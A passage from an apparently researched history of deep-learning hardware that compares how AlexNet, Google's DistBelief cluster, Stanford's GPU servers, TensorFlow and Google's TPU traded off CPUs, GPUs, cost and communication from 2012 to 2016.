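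One Xeon E5-2670 would have needed about 15 days to train AlexNet if it had run at its peak speed throughout, which no real program does. If its code had been 60 times slower than the GPU code, the gap Cireşan's group measured, training would have taken nearly two years. A company with excellent programmers and many CPUs could have trained AlexNet in 2012, but three researchers with ordinary CPU software could not have finished in time for the contest.

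The GPU software mattered almost as much as the card. In 2014 Krizhevsky trained a nearly identical network, no longer split into halves, in 98 hours on one K20, a server card. He cites another group that needed 257 hours to train the original design on one K20X, a slightly faster version. In *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* (2013), Yadan and colleagues needed 10.5 days for 100 passes on a single card, which Krizhevsky identifies as a GeForce Titan. His program was more than twice as fast on comparable hardware. He and his co-authors had published the AlexNet code, so other researchers could start from a fast program instead of writing one.

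The equipment was cheap. Two standard GTX 580 cards cost about $1,000 at launch, and two of the 3 GB version presumably cost somewhat more. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the cards would have used about $6 of electricity over a training run.

### The contest result

The contest's main measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of test images for which the correct category was not among an entry's five guesses. Allowing five guesses accounts for photographs that show several things but have only one official label. The stricter top-1 error rate counts only the first guess.

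The winning entry had a top-5 error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers based on hand-designed image features. After the 2010 contest, the best published top-5 error on its test images had fallen only from 28.2 to 25.7 percent before AlexNet reduced it to 17.0 percent.

The 15.3 percent came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all of ImageNet, 15 million images in 22,000 categories. A single network of the kind described above, trained for less than a week on two cards, scored 18.2 percent. One network therefore accounts for eight of the eleven points between the winner and the runner-up, and averaging and the extra data account for the other three. The full entry also took several times as much computing as a single run.

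### What the GPUs contributed

GPUs improved accuracy indirectly, by shortening training enough for researchers to use a larger network, more passes over the examples and more trials. Given the same starting weights and examples, a CPU would arrive at essentially the same network, and Cireşan's group used this fact to check its GPU program against a slower CPU version.

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured one effect of hardware directly by training a smaller network, with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, on a single card. The two-card network's top-5 error was 1.2 points lower, and it trained in slightly less time. The comparison somewhat understates the gain because the smaller network kept the full-sized final layers. Still, 1.2 points is a small part of the lead over the runner-up. Scaling each unit's output by the activity of its neighbors gave the same improvement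 without extra hardware.

AlexNet also saved time by using rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Most earlier networks passed each unit's output through a smooth curve that flattens at both ends, where learning becomes slow. A smaller network trained on a smaller data set reached the same training error six times as fast with ReLUs. If AlexNet gained as much, it would have needed about a month to train without them. A sixfold speedup is larger than the hardware advantage Intel measured for matrix multiplication, and a CPU cluster could have used ReLUs just as well.

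The other problem was overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training images and does poorly on new ones. With 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, AlexNet was very prone to it. The researchers trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half at every training step, so that units don't come to depend on particular other units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps needed, but the speed of the GPUs and the ReLUs helped to offset this. The CPU prepared the cropped and mirrored images while the GPUs worked on the previous batch, so preparing them added no time.

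The effect of data set size is harder to separate from the other factors, because nobody reported AlexNet's accuracy after training on a fraction of the images, such as a tenth. The earlier GPU work gives some indication. Cireşan's group had fast GPUs and convolutional networks in 2011, and its training set of Chinese characters was almost as large as ImageNet's, but each character was a grayscale image of 48 by 48 pixels. AlexNet's input had 65 times as many values per image. Krizhevsky and colleagues argue that networks this large could be trained without severe overfitting only because of large labeled data sets like ImageNet. GPUs able to train such networks and labeled data on this scale both became available around 2010, which helps explain why the result came in 2012 rather than several years earlier.

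### AlexNet and DistBelief on ImageNet

Le and colleagues' network, trained on Google's CPU cluster, also set a record on ImageNet in the same period. Its 15.8 percent is an accuracy, while AlexNet's similar-looking 15.3 percent is an error rate. Google's network also had only one guess among about 22,000 categories. AlexNet's contest allowed five guesses among 1,000, which made a random answer about 100 times as likely to succeed.

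The closest comparison uses the older version of ImageNet, which has about 10,000 categories. Google's network got 19.2 percent of its images right with one guess. A version of AlexNet with one more convolutional layer got 32.6 percent, and the best other published result was 21.9 percent. The groups divided the images into training and test sets differently, but Krizhevsky and colleagues say this has no appreciable effect.

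The 13-point gap is too large to come from the choice of test images, but it doesn't measure GPUs against CPUs, because the networks differed in almost every other way. Unlike Google's network, AlexNet reused its weights across positions and learned only from labeled images, and it had about a seventeenth as many parameters. Running AlexNet on Google's cluster would have closed most of the gap.

The result weakened Google's main technical argument for CPUs, that large image networks would not fit in a GPU's memory. AlexNet barely fit on two GPUs, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that its size was limited mainly by GPU memory and training time. Yet it was far more accurate than a network too large for any GPU of the time. Reusing weights across the image had removed much of the need for a cluster's memory.

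## Stanford repeats Google's experiment on three GPU servers, 2013

Google used 1,000 CPU servers to train the network that learned to detect faces and cats. In 2013 a group at Stanford trained a similar network on three servers with 12 gaming cards between them. Andrew Ng worked on both projects, and Quoc Le helped the Stanford group reproduce his results, which makes this the closest thing to a controlled comparison of CPU clusters and GPU servers. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes the work. "COTS HPC" refers to off-the-shelf parts assembled like a supercomputer. Co-author Bryan Catanzaro worked for NVIDIA, which made the cards.

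### Why the cards needed a faster network

The full cluster had 16 servers, each with two quad-core CPUs and four GTX 680 cards. A GTX 680 had 4 GB of memory and could sustain about a trillion operations per second. The group stopped at four cards per server because beyond four, or perhaps eight, a server can't provide enough data bandwidth, power, cooling and CPU capacity for them. To use more cards, the group had to connect servers, which it did with InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers that carries up to 56 gigabits per second and delivers small messages within microseconds.

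Coates and colleagues justify the choice with an example. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the network and works on different images. Suppose the network has 250 million parameters, which take up 1 GB. A GPU can compute a gradient in milliseconds per image, but copying 1 GB (8 gigabits) to another machine takes at least 8 seconds over one-gigabit Ethernet, or about 0.14 seconds at InfiniBand's peak rate.

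The Stanford group describes the gap between computing time and transfer time on Ethernet as several orders of magnitude. This slightly overstates the gap, because they compare the time to process one image with the time for a transfer that is needed only once per batch. Each weight in such a network needs about six operations per image, so the group's batch of 96 images takes about 144 billion operations, or 0.14 seconds. With a transfer after every batch, the GPU would sit idle 98 percent of the time on Ethernet. Even on InfiniBand it would sit idle about half the time, so the group did not use data parallelism.

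The same arithmetic shows why Google could not simply have put GPUs in its existing servers. Each copy of its billion-parameter network ran on 169 machines, and each machine fetched about 24 MB of parameters per batch. A GTX 680 in each machine would take about 4 milliseconds to compute that machine's share of a 100-image batch. Fetching the parameters over a one-gigabit link would take 190 milliseconds, and sending the gradients back would add to the traffic. The card would be busy about 2 percent of the time, so a faster card would make almost no difference. Fetching less often would have left the copies training on more outdated values.

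Google's links may have been faster than one gigabit per second. Dean and colleagues don't give the link speed of their machines, but *Jupiter Rising* (Singh, Ong and colleagues, 2015) reports that servers in the 2008 generation of Google's data center networks had connections in multiples of one gigabit per second. Those in the 2009 generation had multiples of ten, and the 2012 generation allowed 40. At ten gigabits per second, the 24 MB would take 19 milliseconds to send, and the card would still be idle more than 80 percent of the time.

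Training jobs also had to share those links with other data center traffic, including storage, web search and advertising. Google's newest network in 2015 had enough total capacity for 100,000 servers to exchange data at ten gigabits per second each, according to Google Cloud's *A visual look at Google's innovation in Global Network Infrastructure* (2015). That rate is less than a fifth of the speed of each Stanford server's InfiniBand adapter.

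### One tile per GPU

The Stanford group split a single copy of the network across all the GPUs, which worked on the same 96 images at the same time. Each weight stayed on the GPU that used it, so the GPUs exchanged only the outputs of units and, in the backward pass, their gradients. The system therefore needed no parameter server, and no GPU worked with outdated parameters.

The drawback is that every GPU has to wait for the slowest one. Google could not accept these delays on its shared machines. According to We Need More Science's *The Hot Yet Little-Known Trend That'll Supercharge AI* (2015), a repost of a Wired article, Ng found that with 1,000 machines, a server broke down every day and slowed the calculation. A small cluster has far fewer delays. If each machine had a one in a thousand chance of stalling on each step, 16 machines would lose time on 1.6 percent of steps, compared with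 57 percent for Google's 845.

The group divided the work by arranging the GPUs in a grid and cutting the image into tiles. With four GPUs, each takes a 100-by-100-pixel quarter of the 200-by-200 image and computes the units above that quarter in every layer. Each unit in the first layer looks at a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, so a unit at the edge of a tile needs some pixels from the next one. If its patch extends 10 pixels across the border, each GPU has to fetch 2,100 pixels in addition to its own 10,000. For 96 color images that is 2.4 MB, about 1/400 of the 1 GB of parameters in the group's example. InfiniBand can deliver it in about a third of a millisecond, while one-gigabit Ethernet needs 19 milliseconds. The GPUs have to exchange data like this for each layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, so even this smaller amount was too much for Ethernet.

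Writing code for all these exchanges by hand would have been tedious and error-prone, so the group automated them. Each GPU declares which part of a layer's output it will compute and which part of the input it needs. Before each calculation, the software compares these declarations and sends every GPU the data it lacks. The code that does the arithmetic then works only on an ordinary block of local memory, as it would on one GPU.

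Smaller tiles mean relatively more traffic. On 64 GPUs in an 8-by-8 grid, each tile is 25 by 25 pixels, and a GPU in the middle of the grid has to fetch 1,400 pixels in addition to its own 625. Larger networks offset this because their arithmetic grows faster than their traffic. Doubling the units at each position in every layer doubles the numbers that cross the borders between tiles but quadruples the weights in the upper layers. This fits the group's measurements on networks of 185 million to 11.2 billion parameters, where small networks gained little from extra GPUs and the largest gained the most.

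### Turning a sparse calculation into a dense one

Splitting the network solved the communication problem, but the arithmetic on each card was still slow. A 200-by-200 color image has 120,000 input values, and each first-layer unit uses only 1,200 of them, so 99 percent of the entries in the weight matrix are zero. Software for dense matrices would spend most of its time multiplying by zero, and general software for sparse matrices is much slower. The group's first attempt reached 300 billion operations per second on a card capable of more than a trillion.

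To solve this, the group changed the network slightly, arranging units in blocks so that all the units in a block take input from the same patch. In the main experiment a block was 4 units wide, 4 high and 8 deep, or 128 units. Their weights form a 128 by 1,200 table with no zeros, and the inputs they need from a batch form a 1,200 by 96 table. The calculation for a block is therefore an ordinary dense matrix multiplication, and the whole layer is a long series of them.

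The forward pass then ran at 885 billion operations per second, compared with 1,080 billion for a standard dense multiplication on the same card. The two main calculations in the backward pass reached 808 and 702 billion. To keep the total number of units the same, the group had to space the patches four pixels apart, so the network covered the image more coarsely. Google had also let several units share a patch (8 to 36 in Dean and colleagues' ImageNet tests), but the Stanford group chose its block size to suit the GPU.

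### The results

With this design, three machines could train a billion-parameter network in a couple of days. To repeat Google's experiment, Coates and colleagues trained a network of 1.8 billion parameters on 10 million unlabeled YouTube thumbnails and looked for single units that responded to faces, human bodies or cats. They then used all 16 machines to train a network of 11.2 billion parameters on the same images.

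The larger network took about three days to train. One step on its top three layers took just under 0.6 seconds, so one pass through the 10 million images, or about 104,000 batches, took about 17 hours. The group made two passes for each of the upper two thirds of the network, and the first third trained quickly.

The network's parameters alone took up 45 GB, eleven times the memory of one GTX 680, but the 64 cards had 256 GB in total. The network was more than six times as large as the largest that Dean and colleagues had trained, which answered their objection that GPUs had too little memory.

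The table shows the share of test images that the best unit in each network classified correctly. Always answering "no" would score about 65 percent.

| | Google, 1 billion parameters | Stanford, 1.8 billion | Stanford, 11.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The smaller Stanford network beat Google's on faces and bodies and did slightly worse on cats. The larger one had six times as many parameters and trained on a larger cluster, but it did worse than the smaller one on all three, and worse than Google's on bodies and cats.

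This surprised Coates and colleagues. Extra tuning helped slightly, but they suspected that networks of this size might need new algorithms. The training goal may explain the result, because the network learned only to reproduce its input, not to recognize faces or cats. When they trained all the layers of a network together instead of one group at a time, it met the training goal better, but its detectors did not improve. More computing can therefore make a network better at its training task without making it better at the task researchers care about.

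The accuracy of the single best unit is a crude measure of a network. Google had also retrained its network on labeled images. The Stanford group did not, and the larger network might have done better on that test. But the experiment does not support the idea that this algorithm needed only more hardware. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters and trained on labeled images, had shown much clearer gains the year before.

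The two systems also differed in ways unrelated to hardware. Google trained all the layers together, while Stanford trained them in three stages. Google used separate weights to encode and reconstruct each image, while Stanford saved memory by using the same weights for both. The patches, training images and test images differed too. Stanford reweighted its test set to make the scores comparable, but any of these differences could explain a gap of a few points. Neither group measured how long its system needed to reach a given accuracy, so the two training times are only roughly comparable.

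### Testing the price comparison

The press was more interested in the cost. In June 2013, The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* repeated Wired's estimate that Google's equipment cost about $1 million and Stanford's about $20,000.

The Stanford figure is plausible. A GTX 680 cost a little over $400, according to SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb*, so 12 cards come to about $5,000, which leaves $15,000 for three servers and their network. The Google figure looks too low as a purchase price, because it works out to $1,000 per 16-core server, and a pair of eight-core Xeons of the kind Intel sold in 2012 listed for $3,100. In *Accelerating Understanding* (2014), Steve Oberlin, NVIDIA's chief technology officer for accelerated computing, used figures of $5 million and 600 kilowatts for Google's cluster, and $33,000 and 4 kilowatts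 for the three GPU servers.

The comparison is between the price of owning 1,000 servers and the price of owning three, although Google needed its servers for only three days. By Oberlin's figures, and assuming the servers last four years, three days of Google's cluster cost about $10,300 in equipment and $4,300 in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $14,600 in total. For a single experiment, borrowing the CPU servers was cheaper than buying the GPU servers. The GPU servers would have paid for themselves on the third experiment, or on the eighth if the CPU servers would otherwise have stood idle and only their electricity counted. These figures exclude the labor of writing the software, which the Stanford group says took significant effort.

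A university group had no fleet of servers like Google's to borrow, so purchase prices were the right comparison for it. Google also had good reason to buy GPU servers if it expected to train many networks, but it would have saved much less than the headlines suggested, and its researchers would have had to give up the system they had just built.

Some of the savings in the comparison also came from the rest of Stanford's design, not from the GPUs. If Google's 16,000 cores were in 2012-type Xeons, their combined peak was about 670 trillion operations per second. Stanford's 12 cards sustained about 11 trillion at best. Even if Google's chips were half as fast, their peak was about 30 times the rate Stanford sustained on a similar job that took a similar time. Most of Google's capacity must have been lost to communication, waiting and untuned code.

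About 36 of those Xeons, in 18 servers, could match the 12 cards if they ran at 90 percent of their peak. Intel's researchers came close to that on matrix multiplication. The cluster would also have needed InfiniBand and the same careful programming. By this rough estimate, tighter design would account for the drop from 1,000 servers to 18, and GPUs for the drop from 18 to three. Even so, the 36 Xeons would have cost about $56,000 at list price, more than ten times as much as the cards.

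### NVIDIA's use of the comparison

NVIDIA publicized the result within days of publication. R&D World's *World's Largest Artificial Neural Network* (2013) carries the company's claim that a bigger network is likely to be more accurate at tasks such as recognizing objects, but the paper NVIDIA was publicizing had found the opposite.

In March 2014, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, brought the comparison to a larger audience in his keynote at the company's annual conference. Parrish's *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain* reports that Huang compared three servers with 18,432 GPU cores to Google's 16,000 CPU cores, though the two kinds of core are not comparable, and claimed a hundredfold saving in both energy and cost.

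Oberlin's slides for a supercomputing audience that year showed the $5 million figure next to Wired's headline about a "$1M Artificial Brain". A vendor's release that DIGITIMES carried in 2016 listed 2,000 servers in Google's cluster, twice the earlier number, and gave a higher price for the three GPU servers, about $50,000.

NVIDIA later claimed in *Accelerating AI with GPUs* that 12 of its GPUs delivered the deep learning performance of 2,000 CPUs, or about 167 CPUs per GPU. Even Rupp's comparison of peak speeds found that a GPU was at most 15 times as fast as a CPU. NVIDIA's claim is roughly true of the two systems as their owners ran them, but it is a poor guide to the speed of the chips. Companies that wanted the same gain had to rebuild their networks and software as well as buy GPUs, which Ng and Coates later did at Baidu, the Chinese search company.

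## Google moves from DistBelief to GPUs and its own chips, 2013 to 2016

Google hired Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever within months of their contest win with AlexNet, yet it trained its next contest winner on CPUs. The three had put themselves up for auction in December 2012. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) places the sale in a hotel at Lake Tahoe. *In ‘Genius Makers’ Cade Metz Tells Tale* (Finkle), a post on NVIDIA's blog about Metz's book, describes their move to Google. By the end of 2016 the company had moved much of its training to GPUs, written a successor to DistBelief and installed a chip of its own design in its data centers.

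### The first large GPU purchase

The clearest record of Google's GPU purchase is a remark in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), a paper about Google's own inference chip. Jouppi, Young and colleagues write that a forecast made in 2013 led Google to design that chip, and that the company "bought off-the-shelf GPUs for training". They don't give the number of GPUs or the cost, and say that Google can't publish what it pays for chips, for business reasons.

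Google replaced DistBelief with TensorFlow. The white paper *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) describes training systems that run on hundreds of specialized machines with thousands of GPUs, so Google presumably owned at least that many GPUs by November 2015.

Google kept training some models on CPUs after it bought GPUs. Its speech researchers had used a GPU workstation since at least 2012 while other teams relied on DistBelief, and two papers from September 2014 show that this division continued.

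### GoogLeNet, trained on CPUs

Google won the 2014 ImageNet contest with GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network. Its top-5 error was 6.67 percent, compared with 15.3 percent for AlexNet in 2012. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) report in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* that they trained it with DistBelief, using asynchronous updates and only CPUs.

The network was small, which suited a cluster with slow connections. Szegedy and colleagues say it has a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters, although their layer-by-layer figures add up to about 6.8 million, or a ninth. Either way, a copy of the network could fetch all its parameters over a one-gigabit link in about 0.2 seconds, compared with almost two seconds for AlexNet.

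Much of the saving came from small filters that shrink the data before larger filters process it. In one part of the network, 32 filters look at patches of 5 by 5 points, and each point holds 192 numbers. Applied directly to this data, the filters would need 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet first reduces the 192 numbers at each point to 16, which takes 3,072 weights, and the 32 filters then need only 12,800. This cuts the number of weights to about a tenth, and the arithmetic falls by the same factor because the network applies every weight at every position.

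Szegedy and colleagues started from a theory that favors sparse networks, in which most of the possible connections are missing. They decided against building one because computers handle irregular sparse calculations badly. They argued that even if a sparse network needed only a hundredth of the arithmetic, the time spent looking up scattered numbers in memory would cancel its advantage. Highly tuned software made dense matrix calculations faster still by comparison. They therefore approximated the sparse structure with dense blocks. This limit applied to CPUs as well as GPUs, so the available machines influenced the choice of network even for researchers who had not yet moved to GPUs.

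They also guessed that a few high-end GPUs could have trained GoogLeNet within a week, with memory as the main obstacle. *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014) allows a rough check. It reports that GoogLeNet's structure suited CPUs very well but suited the GPU software of the time less well. On a K40, a server card slightly faster than the K20X, one batch took 3.2 seconds with the popular Caffe library. If the batch held 128 images, as the test setup suggests, the card processed 40 images per second. Training for 100 passes over ImageNet would then take one card about 35 days, or five cards a week if they shared the work perfectly, so the guess was slightly optimistic for the software of 2014.

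Better software soon made GPUs more attractive for this network. In a May 2016 draft of a second paper on TensorFlow, Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) cite a benchmark that timed GoogLeNet on one NVIDIA Titan X card. A training step took 1,935 milliseconds with Caffe, 445 with TensorFlow and 270 with Neon, a library with hand-tuned code. TensorFlow was therefore about four times as fast as Caffe, and Neon about seven times.

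Szegedy and colleagues don't explain why they stayed with CPUs. DistBelief worked, and *A Survey on Distributed Machine Learning* (2019) notes that it did not support distributed training on GPUs when Dean and colleagues described it in 2012. Google added GPU support later. The people thanked in the GoogLeNet paper for help with the CPU system include Krizhevsky and Sutskever, who had trained AlexNet on two gaming cards.

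### A translation network on eight GPUs

In the same month, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described a network that translated English into French and was trained on a single machine with eight GPUs. Le, who had led the YouTube experiment on 1,000 CPU servers, was now working on GPUs.

The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward from each word to the next. Its 384 million parameters take up about 1.5 GB. Fetching them all over a one-gigabit link would take 12 seconds, so running many copies on separate servers would have been slow. Sutskever and colleagues instead split a single copy among cards in the same machine. Four cards each ran one of the network's four layers and sent results to the next card as soon as they were ready. The other four shared the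 output layer, which scores each of 80,000 French words as the possible next word in the translation.

One GPU processed about 1,700 words per second, and eight processed 6,300, which is 3.7 times as fast. The work was split unevenly, but the busiest GPU did only about a seventh of the multiplications, so a program with no overhead would have run about seven times as fast. Training made 7.5 passes over 652 million words, which took about ten days on eight GPUs and would have taken about 33 on one.

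Five such networks combined scored 34.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, compared with 33.3 for an established phrase-based system. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014), published the following month, describes training a six-layer version with the work divided in the same way, which took 10 to 14 days on an eight-GPU machine.

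Google's image researchers made the same move within about 15 months. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (December 2015) describes Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet that needs about three times as much arithmetic per image. The researchers trained 50 copies for 100 passes over the training data, with each copy processing 32 images at a time on one GPU of the same generation as the K20X. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (February 2016) describes the next version, trained with 20 copies on the same generation of GPU. Both projects used TensorFlow instead of DistBelief.

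### Why Google replaced DistBelief

GPUs were only one reason Google moved away from DistBelief. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016), the final version of the May draft, lists the problems Google's researchers had with the old system. Most of them concern the kinds of networks and training methods it allowed.

DistBelief users built networks by stacking ready-made layers with a short Python script. To create a new kind of layer, they had to write it in C++, a harder language that many machine learning researchers did not use. Changing how training updated the parameters meant rewriting part of the parameter server. Momentum, a popular method, keeps a running sum of past gradients for each parameter and moves the parameter along that sum. It takes only a line or two of mathematics, but the server had to store an extra number for every parameter, so someone had to change its C++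 code. According to the May draft, most of DistBelief's users could not make such changes themselves.

Every DistBelief worker also repeated a fixed cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update. This worked for networks that pass data straight from the first layer to the last, but not for recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which contain loops, or for methods that train two networks in alternation or learn from a video game simulator. The translation network was therefore a poor fit for DistBelief on any chip.

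Google had designed DistBelief for one platform, a large cluster of multicore servers. It added GPU support when it became clear that convolutional networks needed it, but the system remained too cumbersome for small jobs. Many researchers wanted to develop a network on a workstation with a GPU, train the same code on a cluster, and then run the result in an online service or on a phone, but each stage needed its own software.

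TensorFlow describes a network as a graph of small operations, such as one matrix multiplication or one addition, instead of a stack of large layers. Each operation can have a separate version for each type of chip. Before a run, the software assigns every operation to a chip. The 2015 version simulated the run and gave each operation to the chip that would finish it soonest, counting the time to move data there. Where data must pass between chips, the software cuts the graph and inserts a pair of operations to send and receive it. A researcher can therefore move a network from CPUs to GPUs without rewriting it, as long as someone has written a GPU version of each operation.

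Abadi and colleagues chose this design partly because, as they wrote in the May draft, it was "difficult to predict the next popular architecture" for machine learning. By then Google was already using TensorFlow on its own chips as well as on CPUs and GPUs. Parameter servers still held the parameters, but they now ran the same software as the other machines, and researchers could program them in the same way.

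The white paper by Abadi and colleagues describes the considerable effort it took to move Inception, an image network with 36,000 operations in TensorFlow, to the new system. The team found it hard to tell whether the new version was correct, because training involves chance and a mistake might appear only after hours of computing. They began with a much smaller network, then compared the old and new systems with learning switched off, so that any difference had to come from a bug. They also got the program working on one machine before trying several, and tracked down inconsistencies in the numerical code.

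The new version trained six times as fast as the DistBelief version. Abadi and colleagues don't say which chips each version used, so the figure can't be read as a comparison of GPUs and CPUs. At least some of the gain probably came from better software.

By November 2015, dozens of Google's internal DistBelief users had switched to TensorFlow. According to papers from 2016, more than 60 Google teams had used TensorFlow by May and more than 150 by November. Google also released TensorFlow to the public, which it had not done with DistBelief.

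### The return to synchronous training

With fewer, faster machines, Google could also reconsider DistBelief's asynchronous training, whose drawback was that gradients were out of date by the time they reached the parameter server.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, measured this delay while training an 18-layer Inception network with 40 workers. On average, the gradients for the last layer arrived after about 14.5 other updates, and those for the first layer after 39. The first layer's delay is longer because a worker needs that layer's parameters at the start of the forward pass but calculates their gradients at the end of the backward pass, so other workers have the most time to change them.

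To measure the effect of old gradients, Chen and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with gradients of different ages. With fresh gradients, the network misread 0.36 percent of test digits. The error rose to 0.47 percent when gradients were 20 updates old on average, and to 0.79 percent at 50 updates. Above about 15 updates, training also became unstable, so they had to introduce the delay gradually and use smaller steps, and they still had to restart some runs. DistBelief's speech tests had needed a similar slow start, with delays of about 199 updates in the fastest run.

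Synchronous training removes the delay. Every worker starts from the same parameters, and the parameter servers wait for all the gradients, average them and make one update. The result is the same as training on one machine with a very large batch, but each step takes as long as the slowest worker. When Chen and colleagues timed this on 100 GPUs, 98 gradients arrived within two seconds in 80 percent of steps, but all 100 did so in only 30 percent. The longest wait was 310 seconds.

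They solved this by using a few more workers than necessary and ignoring the last to finish. They estimated that with 100 machines, it was best to update the parameters as soon as 96 gradients had arrived and discard the other four. Discarding more would shorten each step but make the average gradient less accurate, so training would take more steps. In their tests, training took 137,500 steps with 50 gradients per step and 76,200 with 100.

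Chen and colleagues then compared the two methods on ImageNet. Synchronous training with spare workers was about half a percentage point more accurate. With 212 workers, it finished 18 hours sooner than asynchronous training, and with 106 it finished six hours sooner. With 53 workers it took three hours longer, so it was faster only at larger scale, where asynchronous gradients are most out of date.

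Synchronous training does not require GPUs, but they made it practical. Abadi and colleagues argue in the May draft that it might now be faster because GPUs allow training on hundreds of machines instead of thousands. If each machine stalls on one step in a thousand, a cluster of 100 loses time on about 10 percent of its steps, compared with 57 percent for the 845 machines of the YouTube experiment. The GPUs that Chen and colleagues timed varied more than this, but ignoring the slowest four avoided most of the delay. Google had designed TensorFlow for asynchronous training and in 2016 was still only experimenting with synchronous training.

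### Voice search and the TPU

Training was a research expense, but running trained networks for the public could become a much larger one. Jouppi and colleagues write that Google had discussed putting GPUs or custom chips in its data centers as early as 2006, but decided against it because the few programs that could use such hardware could run on spare servers at almost no cost.

In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognizing the speech with neural networks on ordinary CPUs would require it to double its data centers.

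Earlier measurements at Google make the projection plausible. The program that Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao tuned in 2011 needed 0.47 seconds on a CPU to process one second of speech, so three minutes would take about 85 seconds. If a billion people spoke to Google for that long each day, about a million copies of the program would have to run day and night, and more at busy times. No fleet has that much spare capacity, so Google would have had to buy servers for every additional minute of speech.

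Google responded with an urgent project to build a chip for inference, the Tensor Processing Unit, aiming for ten times a GPU's performance for the same money. Engineers designed, tested, built and installed it in 15 months, and it ran in Google's data centers from 2015. Jeffrey Dean, who built DistBelief, co-authored the paper on the chip.

The schedule explains several features of the design. The TPU is a card that plugs into an existing server through PCI Express, as a GPU does, and fits into a disk drive slot. The server sends it instructions one by one, so the circuitry for managing its own work takes up only 2 percent of the chip.

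The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies and adds 8-bit numbers. The chip loads weights into the grid, then moves the inputs across it. Each unit multiplies an input by its own weight, adds the product to a running total, and passes the input and the total to neighboring units. The chip reads an input from memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications, which saves energy because reading from memory takes much more energy than arithmetic. At 700 million steps per second, the grid can perform 92 trillion operations per second.

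Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server CPU and one of the two chips on NVIDIA's K80 card, all of which Google had in its data centers in 2015. They used six networks that represented 95 percent of the inference work. The next table shows the largest batch each chip could handle for one of these networks at roughly the required speed. The application's developers required 99 percent of answers within 7 milliseconds.

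| | Batch size | 99 percent of answers within | Answers per second | Share of the chip's best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU | 16 | 7.2 ms | 5,482 | 42% |
| NVIDIA K80 (one chip) | 16 | 6.7 ms | 13,461 | 37% |
| TPU | 200 | 7.0 ms | 225,000 | 80% |

With batches of 64, the GPU could produce 36,465 answers per second, but its responses took longer than the time limit allowed. Across all six networks, the GPU averaged only 1.1 times the speed of the CPU, or 1.9 times when weighted by how much Google used each network. The TPU averaged 14.5 times the speed of the CPU, or 29.2 times with the same weighting. Vanhoucke and colleagues had found in 2011 that a GPU had no advantage when it answered one request at a time, and four years later GPUs still had little advantage under a strict time limit. This helps explain why Google bought GPUs for training but built the TPU for inference.

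The TPU's makers ran this comparison themselves. They left out NVIDIA's newer Maxwell chips, which lacked the memory error protection Google required, and ran the K80 without its faster mode because a full server of cards would have needed more power and cooling. The gap is large enough that these choices probably did not decide the result, but newer GPUs would have narrowed it.

The TPU was also less flexible than the CPU and GPU it outperformed. To reach full speed, it had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add operations for each byte of weights it loaded, compared with 13 for the CPU and 9 for the GPU. Convolutional networks reuse their weights often enough to come close, and one ran at 86 trillion operations per second, but they made up only about 5 percent of the work. On the other networks, the chip spent much of its time waiting for weights, and its average speed over all six was 23 percent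 of the peak. On one LSTM, it was only 1.2 times as fast as the CPU. The engineers also left out support for sparse matrices to save time. The chip was excellent for the dense networks that Google ran most, but it would have been of little use for an algorithm that reused its numbers less.

### What happened to the CPU servers

The new accelerators still needed CPU servers to run in. The servers that Jouppi and colleagues tested had two Intel CPUs and could hold four TPUs or eight GPU chips. The neural network was a small part of each application's code, 100 to 1,500 lines in programs of thousands to millions of lines, and the rest ran on the CPUs. When the accelerators ran a convolutional network at full load, the host server used 52 percent of its own maximum power to serve the GPUs and 69 percent to serve the TPUs. Adding four TPUs increased the server's power use by less than 20 percent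 and made it run that network 80 times as fast.

Training clusters also included parameter servers, machines that stored the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues used 19 of them in a test with 100 GPUs. Some of Google's models of text documents had several terabytes of parameters, far more than one machine could hold.

The CPUs in these tests were newer than those that ran DistBelief in 2011, and Google's papers do not cover what happened to the older machines. But DistBelief ran on servers shared with Google's other services, so Google had no special-purpose CPU cluster to write off when neural network training moved to GPUs. The other services could use the freed capacity until the servers reached the end of their normal working lives.

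When Google replaced DistBelief with TensorFlow, it discarded software that had taken years to build, including the C++ layers, the specialized parameter server and the programs that split networks among CPU servers. More than 50 teams at Google and its sister companies had used DistBelief to put neural networks into products, including search, advertising, maps and YouTube. Any team that moved to TensorFlow had to rebuild its networks there and check that they still worked.

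## Microsoft's CPU system and Baidu's GPU cluster, 2013 to 2015

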